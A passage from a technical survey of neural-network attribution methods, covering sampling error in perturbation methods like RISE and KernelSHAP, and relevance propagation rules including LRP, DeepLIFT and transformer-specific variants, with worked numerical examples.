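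The scores changed very little. Almost no pair of runs differed by more than the reference level that Hwang and colleagues had set, using a measure of distance between whole maps. The rankings changed because many features had nearly equal scores, so a tiny shift could reorder them. Whether this matters depends on how people read the map, and it matters a lot to an applicant who receives only the top three reasons.

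Petsiuk and colleagues measured how often the highest point of a RISE map fell on the object in the picture. For ResNet-50 on one collection of photographs, it did so 88.94% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.61 percentage points over three runs. They took this as evidence that RISE is robust to the randomness of the masks. But an average over thousands of pictures can be stable while the individual maps vary, and Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that sampling makes some of their maps noisy.

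In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) ran RISE on ResNet-50 three times per image, each time with 32,768 new masks, about four times as many as Petsiuk and colleagues had used. Only 389 of 1,000 images produced three maps close enough to count as converged. The exact number means little because it depends on a distance threshold, which they set at the most common distance in their sample and checked by eye. However, they also show that the three maps for a picture of a goldfish remained visibly different after all 32,768 masks. When they lowered the probability of keeping a cell from 0.5 to 0.1, the maps for this picture did converge, but only towards the end. This change also alters what RISE estimates, because it then averages over images that are mostly blank.

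*GeoXplain* (2026) reports how agreement grows with the number of masks. For a weather forecasting model, the correlation between maps from independent sets of masks rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. We can compare this with the square-root rule. If every map is the same underlying pattern plus random error whose variance is proportional to 1/N, the correlation between two maps is

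r = 1 / (1 + c/N)

for some constant c. A correlation of 0.06 at N = 32 gives c ≈ 500, which predicts a correlation of 0.67 at N = 1,024. The measured value is almost the same. By this rule, a correlation of 0.95 would take about 9,500 masks. The numbers are averages over only nine variants of the test cases, so the close match may be partly luck.

### Reducing the sampling error

Drawing more masks reduces the random error, but halving it takes four times as many runs. Choosing better masks reduces it with fewer runs. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) pairs every random mask with its complement, which keeps exactly the parts that the first mask removes. Each part then appears once in each pair, so all parts are present equally often.

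Pairing also helps RISE in the example network. The pair "both" and "neither" gives an average difference of 0, and the pair "x1 only" and "x2 only" gives (18 − 4)/2 = 7, so the standard deviation per pair is 3.5. With four pairs, or eight runs, two standard errors equal the gap of 3.5. Independent masks need about 24 runs to reach the same point. For KernelSHAP, a single pair contains both masks between empty and full, so the scores are exactly 8.5 and 1.5 every time.

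Covert and Lee tested pairing on four tabular datasets. On average, KernelSHAP with paired masks needed about a ninth as many samples to reach a given accuracy as it did without pairing. The reduction ranged from 2.5-fold on a breast cancer dataset to almost 14-fold on German Credit.

They also tried a provably unbiased version of KernelSHAP, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many runs. It did much worse, needing about 30 times as many samples on census data as the original, which had almost no bias anyway. The only difference is that the original calculates how often parts occur together from the masks it has drawn, while the unbiased version uses the theoretical frequencies. RISE also uses a theoretical frequency when it divides by the expected number of masks.

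In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) changed how likely KernelSHAP is to draw each mask. The original method more often draws masks that keep very few or nearly all of the parts. With ten parts, it draws a mask with one part almost three times as often as a mask with five. A leverage score measures how much one observation can influence a regression. Musco and Witter proved that in this regression, a mask that keeps s of the d parts has a leverage score of 1/C(d, s). Drawing masks in proportion to their leverage scores therefore makes every size equally likely, so their method picks a size at random and then a random mask of that size. It also draws masks in pairs and never draws the same mask twice.

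They tested it on eight tabular datasets, using tree-based models for which a fast algorithm gives the exact Shapley values. With ten samples per feature, its average error was about half that of the optimised KernelSHAP in the standard software library, which already uses pairs. On the Communities dataset, the mean squared error relative to the size of the true scores was 0.118 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version and 0.014 for the new method. Pairing alone reduced the error about fourfold or more, which accounted for most of the improvement.

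The results for Iris, a dataset with only four features, show most clearly that the randomness comes from sampling the masks. Four features allow 16 masks, and the budget was 40 runs. The two methods that avoid repeating masks ran all 16, and their error fell to practically zero. Plain KernelSHAP sampled masks with repetition and still had a mean relative error of 0.033, although 40 runs were more than enough for an exact answer.

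Musco and Witter also proved that the number of runs needed for a good fit grows only slightly faster than the number of parts. This guarantee covers the fit of the regression, but the error in the scores also depends on how well a sum of separate effects can describe the network. Strong interactions therefore make the estimate less accurate. According to Musco and Witter, a 2025 framework by Tyler Chen and colleagues extends such guarantees to KernelSHAP. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing helps KernelSHAP's regression, and gives an example in which 256 samples produced very accurate estimates on average.

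Choosing better masks can't remove the variation that comes from background examples. Hwang and colleagues tried compress then explain, a recent method that selects a small background set that represents the full data more closely than a random sample. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, it reduced disagreement about the leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0%.

All these gains are for tabular data with at most a few hundred features. Images and long prompts have more parts, and the networks that process them are slower. The methods that save queries for language models also rely on other shortcuts.

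### Knowing when to stop

Since the error shrinks at a known rate, a program can estimate it during the run and stop when it is small enough. Covert and Lee stop when the largest standard error among the scores falls below a chosen fraction t of the gap between the highest and lowest score. If σ_max is the largest standard deviation per sample, the number of samples required is

N = (1/t²) · (σ_max / (φ_max − φ_min))²

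For KernelSHAP without pairs in the example network, σ_max is 0.5 and the gap is 7. With t = 0.01, this gives 51 samples. The same data provide a confidence interval for every score.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang apply a similar idea to LIME. Each time the lasso is about to add a feature, their method tests whether the leading candidate would probably win again with new samples. If the test is inconclusive, it increases the number of samples from n to

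n' = n · (Z_α / Z_p)²

where Z_p measures how clearly the leading candidate is ahead and Z_α is the required level. A lead of 1 when the required level is 1.64 calls for about 2.7 times as many samples. If two features are equally important, no number of samples will settle the order, so the method also needs an upper limit.

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) presents Bayesian versions of LIME and KernelSHAP that give each score a credible interval, such as a range that contains the feature's importance with 95% probability. The method also estimates how many samples are needed. The credible intervals would help the loan applicant, because overlap between them is a sign that the order of the reasons is uncertain. The intervals do not account for the choice of fill value, which can change a map even without sampling error.

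### A fixed seed makes a map repeatable, not accurate

Fixing the random seed is the easiest way to get the same map twice. For LIME, *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends either doing this or choosing the samples deterministically, but adds that ideally the explanation would hardly depend on the samples.

Fixing the random seed reproduces the same map on every run, including any error in it. Suppose that with a given seed, RISE draws four masks for the example network, which keep x2 only, both inputs, x2 only, and neither input. The scores are then 5 for x1 and 7 for x2, which reverses the correct order. Every later run with this seed gives the same scores, so checking only for repeatability would not reveal the error.

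Hwang and colleagues found an example of this. Some users replace the background examples with a few cluster centres computed by k-means. This greatly reduced the variation between runs, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the resulting maps were about three to eight times as far from the map based on the full background data as maps from random samples were. The cluster centres are a different background, so the method consistently estimated a slightly different quantity.

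### Two other kinds of noise

People also call maps "noisy" or "unstable" for reasons that have nothing to do with sampling. One is sensitivity to small changes in the input. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, treat this separately from convergence. Convergence concerns how close a map from n samples is to the map from infinitely many. Robustness concerns how far the map moves when the input moves. They call a method robust if there is a constant L such that

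‖map(x) − map(x')‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x'‖

for all pairs of inputs x and x'.

A method can fail this test without being random. In the example network, the gradient is (3, 1) when x1 is larger than x2 and (2, 2) when it is smaller. Moving the input from (1.01, 1) to (0.99, 1) barely changes the output but changes the gradient map from (3, 1) to (2, 2). Repeating the calculation at either input gives the same map every time.

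The other is a grainy appearance. Gradient maps of images often look speckled because the gradient can vary sharply between nearby points, but the speckles are identical in every run. RISE maps are sums of smoothly enlarged masks, so they look smooth even when another seed would put the bright areas elsewhere. A single map's appearance is therefore a poor guide to its sampling error, which only repeated runs or an estimated interval can reveal.

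### Backward methods that sample

Some backward methods are also random. SmoothGrad, for instance, averages the gradients of many copies of the input with random noise added. A more recent example is a variant of Integrated Gradients, which follows the straight line from a reference to the input, averages the gradient for each input value along the way, and multiplies that average by the value's total change. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) starts from random points on this line instead of always starting from the reference, and averages the resulting maps.

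For the example network with the reference (0, 0), ordinary Integrated Gradients gives (9, 1). Starting at a fraction s of the way along the line gives (1 − s) · (9, 1). If s is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average map is (4.5, 0.5). With 100 random starting points, the standard error of the average first score is about 0.26.

The sampling is unnecessary. Kamalov and colleagues proved that the average over starting points equals a single average along the line, with the gradient at fraction α weighted by the probability that the starting point lies before α. For evenly spread starting points, that weight is α. Summing over 100 evenly spaced points gives 4.545 for the first score, an error of 0.045, and gives the same answer every time. For smooth functions, the error of this sum falls as 1/m, where m is the number of points, while the error of random sampling falls only as 1/√m. Sampling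 also takes more computation per draw, because each starting point needs its own average along the rest of the line.

Kamalov and colleagues tested this only on simple functions of three variables. They also report that their method cuts the variance of the scores to a third, but this is variance from artificial noise they added to the gradients, not from sampling error. The benefit is doubtful even for that noise. When the gradient is constant along the line, as in the example network, the method halves the scores but cuts the noise's standard deviation by only 42%, so the noise becomes slightly larger relative to the scores.

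## How do backward methods pass relevance from the output to the input?

Backward methods differ mainly in the rule they use to convert the relevance of neurons in one layer into relevance for neurons in the layer below. The plain gradient uses the chain rule. Other methods treat ReLUs differently, average several gradients, or pass down shares of the score instead of gradients.

### The gradient, and the gradient times the input

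Simonyan and colleagues begin with a linear score, w·x + b, in which each pixel's weight shows how much that pixel affects the score. A deep network is not linear, but near a particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. A colour pixel has three gradients, one per colour, and the map shows the largest of the three, ignoring signs. They used such maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but they had trained their network only on labels for whole images, without object positions.

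For the input (3, 1), both ReLUs in the example network are active, so near this input y = 2(x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 3·x1 + x2, and the gradient is (3, 1). Multiplying each component of the gradient by its input value gives (9, 1), a measure of each input's contribution that adds up to the score of 10.

Both maps depend on slopes at a single point, and Shrikumar and colleagues use tiny networks to show how this can mislead. One of them, with h = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) and y = 1 − h, illustrates a problem called saturation. When both inputs are 1, y is 1, and it stays at 1 if either input changes slightly or is set to 0. The gradient, the gradient times the input and leave-one-out therefore all give both inputs a score of 0, although y falls to 0 when both are set to 0.

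Slopes can also jump, which makes the scores jump. For a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 10), the gradient times the input gives x a score of 0 just below 10 and a score of 10.01 at x = 10.01, where the neuron outputs only 0.01. The bias contributes the remaining −10, but a heat map of the inputs does not show it.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

The deconvnet (Zeiler and Fergus) and guided backpropagation (Springenberg and colleagues, 2014) differ from the gradient only at the ReLUs. In this table, z is the sum that enters the ReLU in the forward pass, and g is the value that reaches the ReLU from the layer above in the backward pass.

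| Method | What the ReLU passes down |
|---|---|
| Gradient | g if z is positive, otherwise 0 |
| Deconvnet | g if g is positive, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | g if both are positive, otherwise 0 |

The deconvnet's backward signal does not depend on whether a neuron was active. For the input (1, 3), h2 is zero and the gradient is (2, 2), but the deconvnet still passes a signal through h2 and gives (3, 1).

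Guided backpropagation avoids this, but like the deconvnet it discards negative signals. Suppose the output were y = 2·h1 − h2. The gradient at (3, 1) would be (1, 3), but guided backpropagation drops the −1 that arrives at h2 and gives (2, 2). It would give the same map if the weight of h2 were −100, although the score would be −192 instead of 6. Its maps are often cleaner than gradient maps, but they can miss evidence against the class.

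### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients between a reference x' and the input x, deals with saturation. Its formula is

IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α(x − x')) dα

In the saturated network with the reference (0, 0), both gradients are 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Each input therefore gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the rise in y from 0 to 1. The scores always sum to f(x) − f(x'), a property called completeness.

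*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that any smooth path from x' to x gives the same total, but that the division between the inputs depends on the path. In the example network with reference (0, 0), raising x2 to its full value and then x1 gives (8, 2), while the straight line gives (9, 1). The usual argument for the straight line is that it treats the inputs symmetrically.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019) uses 32 evenly spaced steps from a black image to the input.

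### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, replaced the gradient with relevance. The output neuron starts with relevance equal to the target score. Every neuron then divides its relevance among its inputs, and each input adds up what it receives. Since nothing appears or disappears on the way, every layer has the same total:

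f(x) = … = Σ_k R_k = Σ_j R_j = … = Σ_i R_i

The conservation rule requires the total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer. Bach and colleagues define layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) by such constraints rather than as a single algorithm, so different ways of dividing a neuron's relevance among its inputs can qualify. They also show that conservation alone does not make a map meaningful. If each neuron divided its relevance in proportion to the absolute size of its inputs' contributions, the total would be conserved, but every input would get the same sign as the score, so evidence against the class would look like evidence for it.

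The basic rule, or LRP-0, divides relevance by signed contributions. If neuron j has activation a_j, and w_jk is the weight of its connection to neuron k, then

R_j = Σ_k (a_j·w_jk / Σ_l a_l·w_lk) · R_k

In the example network, the sweep works as follows:

- The output starts with 10. Of this, h1 contributed 2·4 = 8 and h2 contributed 1·2 = 2, so h1 receives 8 and h2 receives 2.
- The sum in h1 was 3 + 1 = 4. Three quarters of its relevance goes to x1 and one quarter to x2, which gives them 6 and 2.
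- The sum in h2 was 3 − 1 = 2. The shares are 3/2 and −1/2, so x1 receives 3 and x2 receives −1.
- In total, x1 has 6 + 3 = 9 and x2 has 2 − 1 = 1, which add up to 10.

The −1 means that x2 lowered h2. Dividing by absolute size would instead give x2 a share of 0.5 from h2, and the map would be (7.5, 2.5).

The result (9, 1) matches the gradient times the input, as it always does in ReLU networks without biases. A bias counts as one more contribution and takes its share of the relevance, so in most real networks relevance is only approximately conserved. ReLUs need no separate rule, because an inactive neuron contributes nothing to the layer above and so receives no relevance from it.

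### The epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron's inputs contribute 5 and −4.9, their sum is 0.1, and the rule gives them 50 and −49 times the neuron's relevance. The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator:

R_j = Σ_k (a_j·w_jk / (ε + Σ_l a_l·w_lk)) · R_k

The constant ε absorbs some relevance, most of all where the contributions are weak or contradictory. With ε = 1 between the hidden layer and the input of the example network, h1 loses a fifth of its relevance and h2 loses a third. The map becomes (6.8, 0.93), so about 2.3 of the original 10 units of relevance disappears.

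The gamma rule favours positive contributions by adding γ times the positive part of each weight, written w⁺:

R_j = Σ_k (a_j·(w_jk + γ·w_jk⁺) / Σ_l a_l·(w_lk + γ·w_lk⁺)) · R_k

With γ = 1, the contributions to h2 change from 3 and −1 to 6 and −1, so x1 receives 2.4 of h2's relevance and x2 receives −0.4. The map is then (8.4, 1.6). As γ grows, the negative share approaches zero and the map approaches (8, 2).

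That limit is the positive-only rule, also called the z⁺-rule. It belongs to the alpha-beta family, which divides relevance separately among the positive and negative contributions. The positive ones receive α times the neuron's relevance and the negative ones −β times, with α − β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only rule. With α = 2 and β = 1, h2 would pass 4 to x1 and −2 to x2. Excitation backpropagation has a different motivation but leads to the positive-only rule too.

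### Different rules for different layers

In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend using different rules in different layers. They would use the basic rule only near the output, because it follows the gradient closely, and gradients in deep networks vary so erratically that the relevance map becomes noisy. The epsilon rule suits the fully connected layers near the top, where each neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer below.

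Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position, make up most of an image classifier. Stacking many of them makes it hard to tell whether a single pixel had a positive or negative effect. Samek and colleagues use the gamma or alpha-beta rule in these layers because both rules favor positive contributions, which spreads relevance over groups of pixels. In their example of a network classifying a picture of a rooster, they apply the epsilon rule to the last two layers and the positive-only rule to the convolutional layers. The resulting relevance map highlights the rooster's head and comb.

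Some layers need their own rules. Max-pooling keeps only the largest of several values, so all of its relevance can go to that value. Average pooling is a weighted sum, so the ordinary rules cover it. The attention layers of transformers need additional rules.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

The main theoretical justification for these rules is deep Taylor decomposition. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point x̃ by its value there plus a sum of slopes times distances:

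f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_i (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂f/∂x_i (x̃)

If f(x̃) is 0, the terms of the sum divide the score among the inputs. For a whole deep network this works badly. There are many points where the score is zero, most of them unlike any real image, and the slopes are noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time. It assumes that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant, R_k ≈ a_k·c_k. An active ReLU neuron is linear, so the expansion is simple, and input j receives

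(a_j − ã_j) · w_jk · c_k

where ã_j is the value of that input at the reference point. Different reference points give different rules. For h2, which has activation 2 and relevance 2, the constant is 1, and the rules correspond to these comparisons:

| Rule | Reference for (x1, x2) | Passed to x1 | Passed to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (0, 0) | 3 | −1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | (1, 0.33) | 2 | −0.67 |
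| Gamma, γ = 1 | (0.6, 0.6) | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Positive-only | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |

The positive-only rule compares the input with the point reached by changing only x1 until h2 switches off. The basic rule compares it with an input of all zeros, which Samek and colleagues consider too far from the actual input. The same reasoning leads to special rules for the first layer, such as one that keeps the reference within the range of possible pixel values.

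This theory shows what each rule compares the input with, but not which comparison is right. It also depends on treating c_k as constant, although the layers above make it vary with the input, and it covers the alpha-beta family only when α = 1 and β = 0. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives the whole family, along with the gradient, from a game in which two players move backward through the network and negative weights pass the turn to the opponent.

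### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, DeepLIFT, explicitly compares the input with a reference input that the user chooses. It runs the network on both and attributes the change in the target score to the changes in the inputs. Instead of slopes, it uses multipliers, which combine through the layers as gradients do. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a ReLU, the "Rescale" rule sets the multiplier to the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in the sum that entered it.

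Take the reference (0, 2) for the example network. There h1 = 2, h2 = 0 and y = 4. On moving to the input (3, 1), the sum in h1 rises from 2 to 4 and its output rises equally, so its multiplier is 1. The sum in h2 rises from −2 to 2, but its output rises only from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1/2. The contributions are

x1: 3 · (2·1 + 1·½) = 7.5

x2: −1 · (2·1 − 1·½) = −1.5

They add up to 6, the rise in y from 4 to 10. With the reference (0, 0), the map would be (9, 1). DeepLIFT also solves the saturation example, giving each input 0.5, because the ReLU's output differs from its value at the reference even though its slope at the actual input is zero.

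The Rescale rule can still give no credit to an input that affects the output. If the network outputs the smaller of two positive inputs and the reference is zero, the rule gives the smaller input all the credit. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately and averages the effect of each with and without the other. For the example network with reference (0, 0), RevealCancel gives (8.5, 1.5), the same as the Shapley values.

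A good reference depends on the data. Shrikumar and colleagues use a blank background for handwritten digits. For DNA, they use the expected frequencies of the four letters, or they use several shuffled copies of the sequence as references and average the resulting maps.

### Why maps for different classes can look alike

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) used the positive-only rule to explain VGG-16's scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph, and the two relevance maps were practically identical.

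This happens because the positive-only rule repeatedly averages. In the example network, h1 passes 75% of its relevance to x1 and 25% to x2, while h2 passes everything to x1. The share of x1 must therefore lie between 75% and 100%, whatever the weights in the final layer. Suppose we add a layer above, in which one neuron passes 60% of its relevance to h1 and 40% to h2, and another does the reverse. x1 then receives 85% of the first neuron's relevance and 90% of the second's. The possible range has shrunk from 25 percentage points to 5, and every further layer can shrink it again.

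Sixt and colleagues proved the general result. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same map. The layers near the output, which distinguish the classes, can then change only the map's overall scale. Convolutional layers slow this convergence because each neuron receives input from a small area.

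Negative shares can show that an input counts against a class. Suppose another class has the score 2·h1 − 3·h2, which is 8 − 6 = 2 for the input (3, 1). The basic rule assigns the inputs relevance (−3, 5), so x1 counts against this class. The positive-only rule leaves out h2 and passes all the relevance through h1. The result is (1.5, 0.5), so x1 again gets more relevance than x2.

### Starting from a contrast between classes

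One remedy is to start the sweep from several classes at once. Contrastive LRP, which Gu, Yang and Tresp proposed in 2018, runs two sweeps. As Sixt and colleagues describe it, one starts from the target logit and the other from all the remaining logits. The map is the difference:

max(0, n(R_target) − n(R_others))

where n scales each map so that its scores add up to 1. If the target's map is (0.85, 0.15) and the other classes' map is (0.90, 0.10), the result is (0, 0.05). It highlights x2, although x1 contributed far more to the target. Contrastive LRP therefore shows what favours the target over its competitors, rather than everything that contributed to its score.

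Softmax-gradient LRP, the method of Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, needs only one sweep. It starts from the gradient of the target's softmax probability with respect to each logit. If the target has probability p_t and another class has probability p_k, the starting relevance is

R_t = p_t·(1 − p_t) for the target, and R_k = −p_t·p_k for each other class

If the network gives the target class a probability of 0.7 and two other classes 0.2 and 0.1, the backward sweep starts with 0.21 for the target and −0.14 and −0.07 for the others. These values add up to zero, and the more probable competitor gets the larger negative value. Chen and colleagues chose this method because it separates the target class well from the rest.

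Neither remedy removes the cause. With fixed rules, the sweep is linear in its starting values, so the result is a weighted difference between the maps for single classes. If positive-only rules have made those maps almost identical, very little remains after the subtraction. Sixt and colleagues likewise found that contrastive LRP made the maps more sensitive to the class but did not stop them from converging.

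### Maps from networks with random weights

If a map depends on what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using the image classifier Inception v3 and smaller networks that classify digits and clothing. They randomised the layers one after another, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original.

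When layers of the network were randomized, the gradient map changed, and so did the map from Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no neural network.

Integrated Gradients and the gradient times the input had mixed results. In their maps of a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape remained visible after several groups of layers had been randomized. The ranking of the pixels stayed similar when signs were ignored, but the rank correlation with signs included fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply by the input, so some of the picture appears in the map whatever the gradient is.

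Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. The gradient maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

Sixt and colleagues extended the weight test to more backward methods, using 200 images. They found a bug in the earlier code that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random. With the bug fixed, randomising the last layer still didn't change those maps. Deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation, the deconvnet and LRP with the usual alpha-beta settings also gave nearly the same maps after randomisation, but the maps from basic LRP and DeepLIFT changed more.

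To test their explanation, Sixt and colleagues started pairs of sweeps from random relevance instead of a class score and measured the cosine similarity of the results, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Every method except basic LRP and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions influence each other during the sweep. When they removed this influence, DeepLIFT converged too, as their theory predicted. Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason, because discarding negative signals makes its sweep non-linear.

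Using different rules in different layers helps only partly. Sixt and colleagues combined the basic rule in the top layers with alpha-beta rules in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights now changed the map, but it mostly made whole regions stronger or weaker and left the details the same. On ResNet-50, the convergence remained. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists LRP as passing the weight test, which is true of the basic rule but not the positive-only rule.

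### Objections to the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that a good method can do badly on this test. Several of them also helped to develop LRP. One objection concerns the measure of similarity. The structural similarity index compares small patches of two maps A and B and includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

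where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Maps made of pure noise have no covariance, so the factor is close to zero and the test counts them as a success. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they pass.

Their other objection is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues found this pattern when they randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer. In ResNet-34, the logits before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated, because shortcut connections carry signals around it. Binder and colleagues also tested the methods by covering image regions with blurred patches, and guided backpropagation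 and several forms of LRP did better than the gradient methods.

The choice of task also matters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. The gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object and gave visibly different maps for a random network.

These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by the weight test. But they do not account for the cat and spaniel maps, where the weights stayed the same and only the target changed. The proof of convergence also does not depend on the similarity index.

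More recent work examines what these maps do show. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that these backward methods display the input information used in a decision, rather than a score for each input. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the weight test as only one of several diagnostics. *Playing the Network Backward* compares the routes that relevance takes through the network instead of the finished maps, and finds that the routes in trained and randomised networks differ even where the maps look alike. So the backward sweep does depend on the learned weights, but some of that dependence is lost when the routes are summed into one number per pixel.

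### The rules are deterministic, but people choose them

None of these rules uses random numbers. As Samek and colleagues note, the forward pass and the redistribution of relevance are both deterministic, so the same network, input, target score and settings give the same map. Only optional additions introduce randomness, such as the noisy copies of the input in SmoothGrad or the shuffled DNA sequences that can serve as references for DeepLIFT.

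The choice of settings can still change the map considerably. For the same input and small network, different LRP rules give x1 scores from 6.8 to 9 and x2 scores from 0.93 to 2. Changing the reference in DeepLIFT changes the score for x2 from 1 to −1.5. With real images, a person may simply prefer the rule whose map looks most sensible.

Alber warns that many backward methods require splitting a network into linear parts, and that different splits can produce different maps. We can rewrite the example network to first compute u = x1 and v = x1 − x2, and then h1 = ReLU(2u − v) and h2 = ReLU(v). This is the same function, since 2u − v = x1 + x2. The basic rule still gives (9, 1), but the positive-only rule now gives (10, 0) instead of (8, 2). The positive-only rule therefore lacks implementation invariance, meaning that its result can change when the same function is written differently.

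## How is relevance passed back through a transformer?

The rules for ReLU networks divide a neuron's relevance among its inputs, which the neuron adds up with fixed weights. A transformer also multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and it repeatedly rescales its vectors. Backward methods for transformers either treat some of these numbers as constants or add new rules for the multiplications and rescaling.

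Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. Residual connections add each block's input to its output, and normalisation steps keep the vectors at a similar scale. The older rules mostly work for the feed-forward block, because it consists of weighted sums and a simple non-linear function, but they run into difficulties with attention and normalisation.

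### The parts that break the older rules

In an attention block, each token's vector produces the query q and key k that determine the attention weights α, and also a value v. The block's output is the weighted average of the values:

o = Σ_t α_t·v_t, with α = softmax(z) and z_t = q·k_t / √d

Attention multiplies q by k and α by v, and both factors in each product depend on the input. Softmax also couples all the tokens, since raising one weight lowers the others.

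Suppose all the vectors are single numbers, the query is 1, the keys are 1.1 and 0, and the values are 4 and 8. The attention weights are then about 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 3 + 2 = 5. Gradient times input gives the two values scores of 3 and 2, which already account for the whole output. But the query and keys also receive scores. Raising the first key lowers the output, because it moves weight from the value 8 to the value 4. This key therefore gets a score of about −0.82, and so does the query, which brings the total to about 3.35 instead of 5.

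Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved in *XAI for Transformers* that, for centred inputs, this discrepancy depends on twice the covariance between the scores z and the vectors being averaged. The covariance is −0.82 in the example. It is rarely zero in practice because the scores are computed from the same tokens as the vectors.

Normalisation causes a larger loss. The usual form, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

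y_i = (x_i − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε)

Doubling every entry of x leaves y almost unchanged. The sum of gradient times input over all entries measures how y responds to this scaling, so it is close to zero. Ali and colleagues showed that the share of relevance passed back is ε / (Var(x) + ε), which is about one millionth for a variance of 1 and a typical ε of 10⁻⁶.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout avoids these problems by using only the attention weights from a single forward pass. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced it to trace information across layers. If A is the matrix of attention weights in a layer and I is the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection, rollout computes

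Â = 0.5·A + 0.5·I

for each layer and multiplies the results from the last layer down to the first. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, this amounts to multiplying the weights along every path from an input token to a final position and adding up the paths.

For example, suppose a transformer has two layers and two tokens, and the first token attends only to itself. The second token attends to the first with a weight of 0.6 in layer one and 0.2 in layer two. Rollout halves these weights to account for the residual connection, giving 0.3 and 0.1. Information from the first token can reach the second position in layer two (1 · 0.1), or reach it in layer one and stay there through layer two (0.3 · 0.9). The first token's rollout score is therefore 0.1 + 0.27 = 0.37, and the second token's is the remaining 0.63.

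Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout correlated better than raw attention with input gradients and with the effect of blanking out tokens. But rollout assumes that tokens mix linearly in proportion to the attention weights, as *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) explains. Like raw attention weights, it ignores the value vectors. It also ignores the feed-forward blocks and assumes that every residual connection carries exactly half of the information. Because it doesn't use the target score, it gives the same map for every class and can't show evidence against a class.

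*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) made rollout specific to a class by weighting the attention maps with gradients and relevance. The method discards negative contributions along the way, so it still can't show evidence against the class.

### CP-LRP: treating attention weights as constants

Ali and colleagues keep the attention weights fixed during the backward pass. Attention then becomes an ordinary weighted sum, and the basic LRP rule applies:

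R(v_t) = (α_t·v_t / Σ_u α_u·v_u) · R(o)

In the example, the relevance of 5 splits into 3 for the first value and 2 for the second. The query and keys receive none. Relevance then passes from the values to the token vectors that produced them.

For LayerNorm, the method treats the standard deviation as a constant. The vector (3, 1) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so it becomes (1, −1). The first output is 0.5·3 − 0.5·1, and if its relevance is 1, the inputs receive 1.5 and −0.5. Gradient times input would give both inputs zero.

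The method is usually called CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. It avoids the losses in attention and normalisation, but it explains only how the network used its attention weights, not why it had those weights. If a word's only role is to direct attention to another word, CP-LRP assigns it no relevance.

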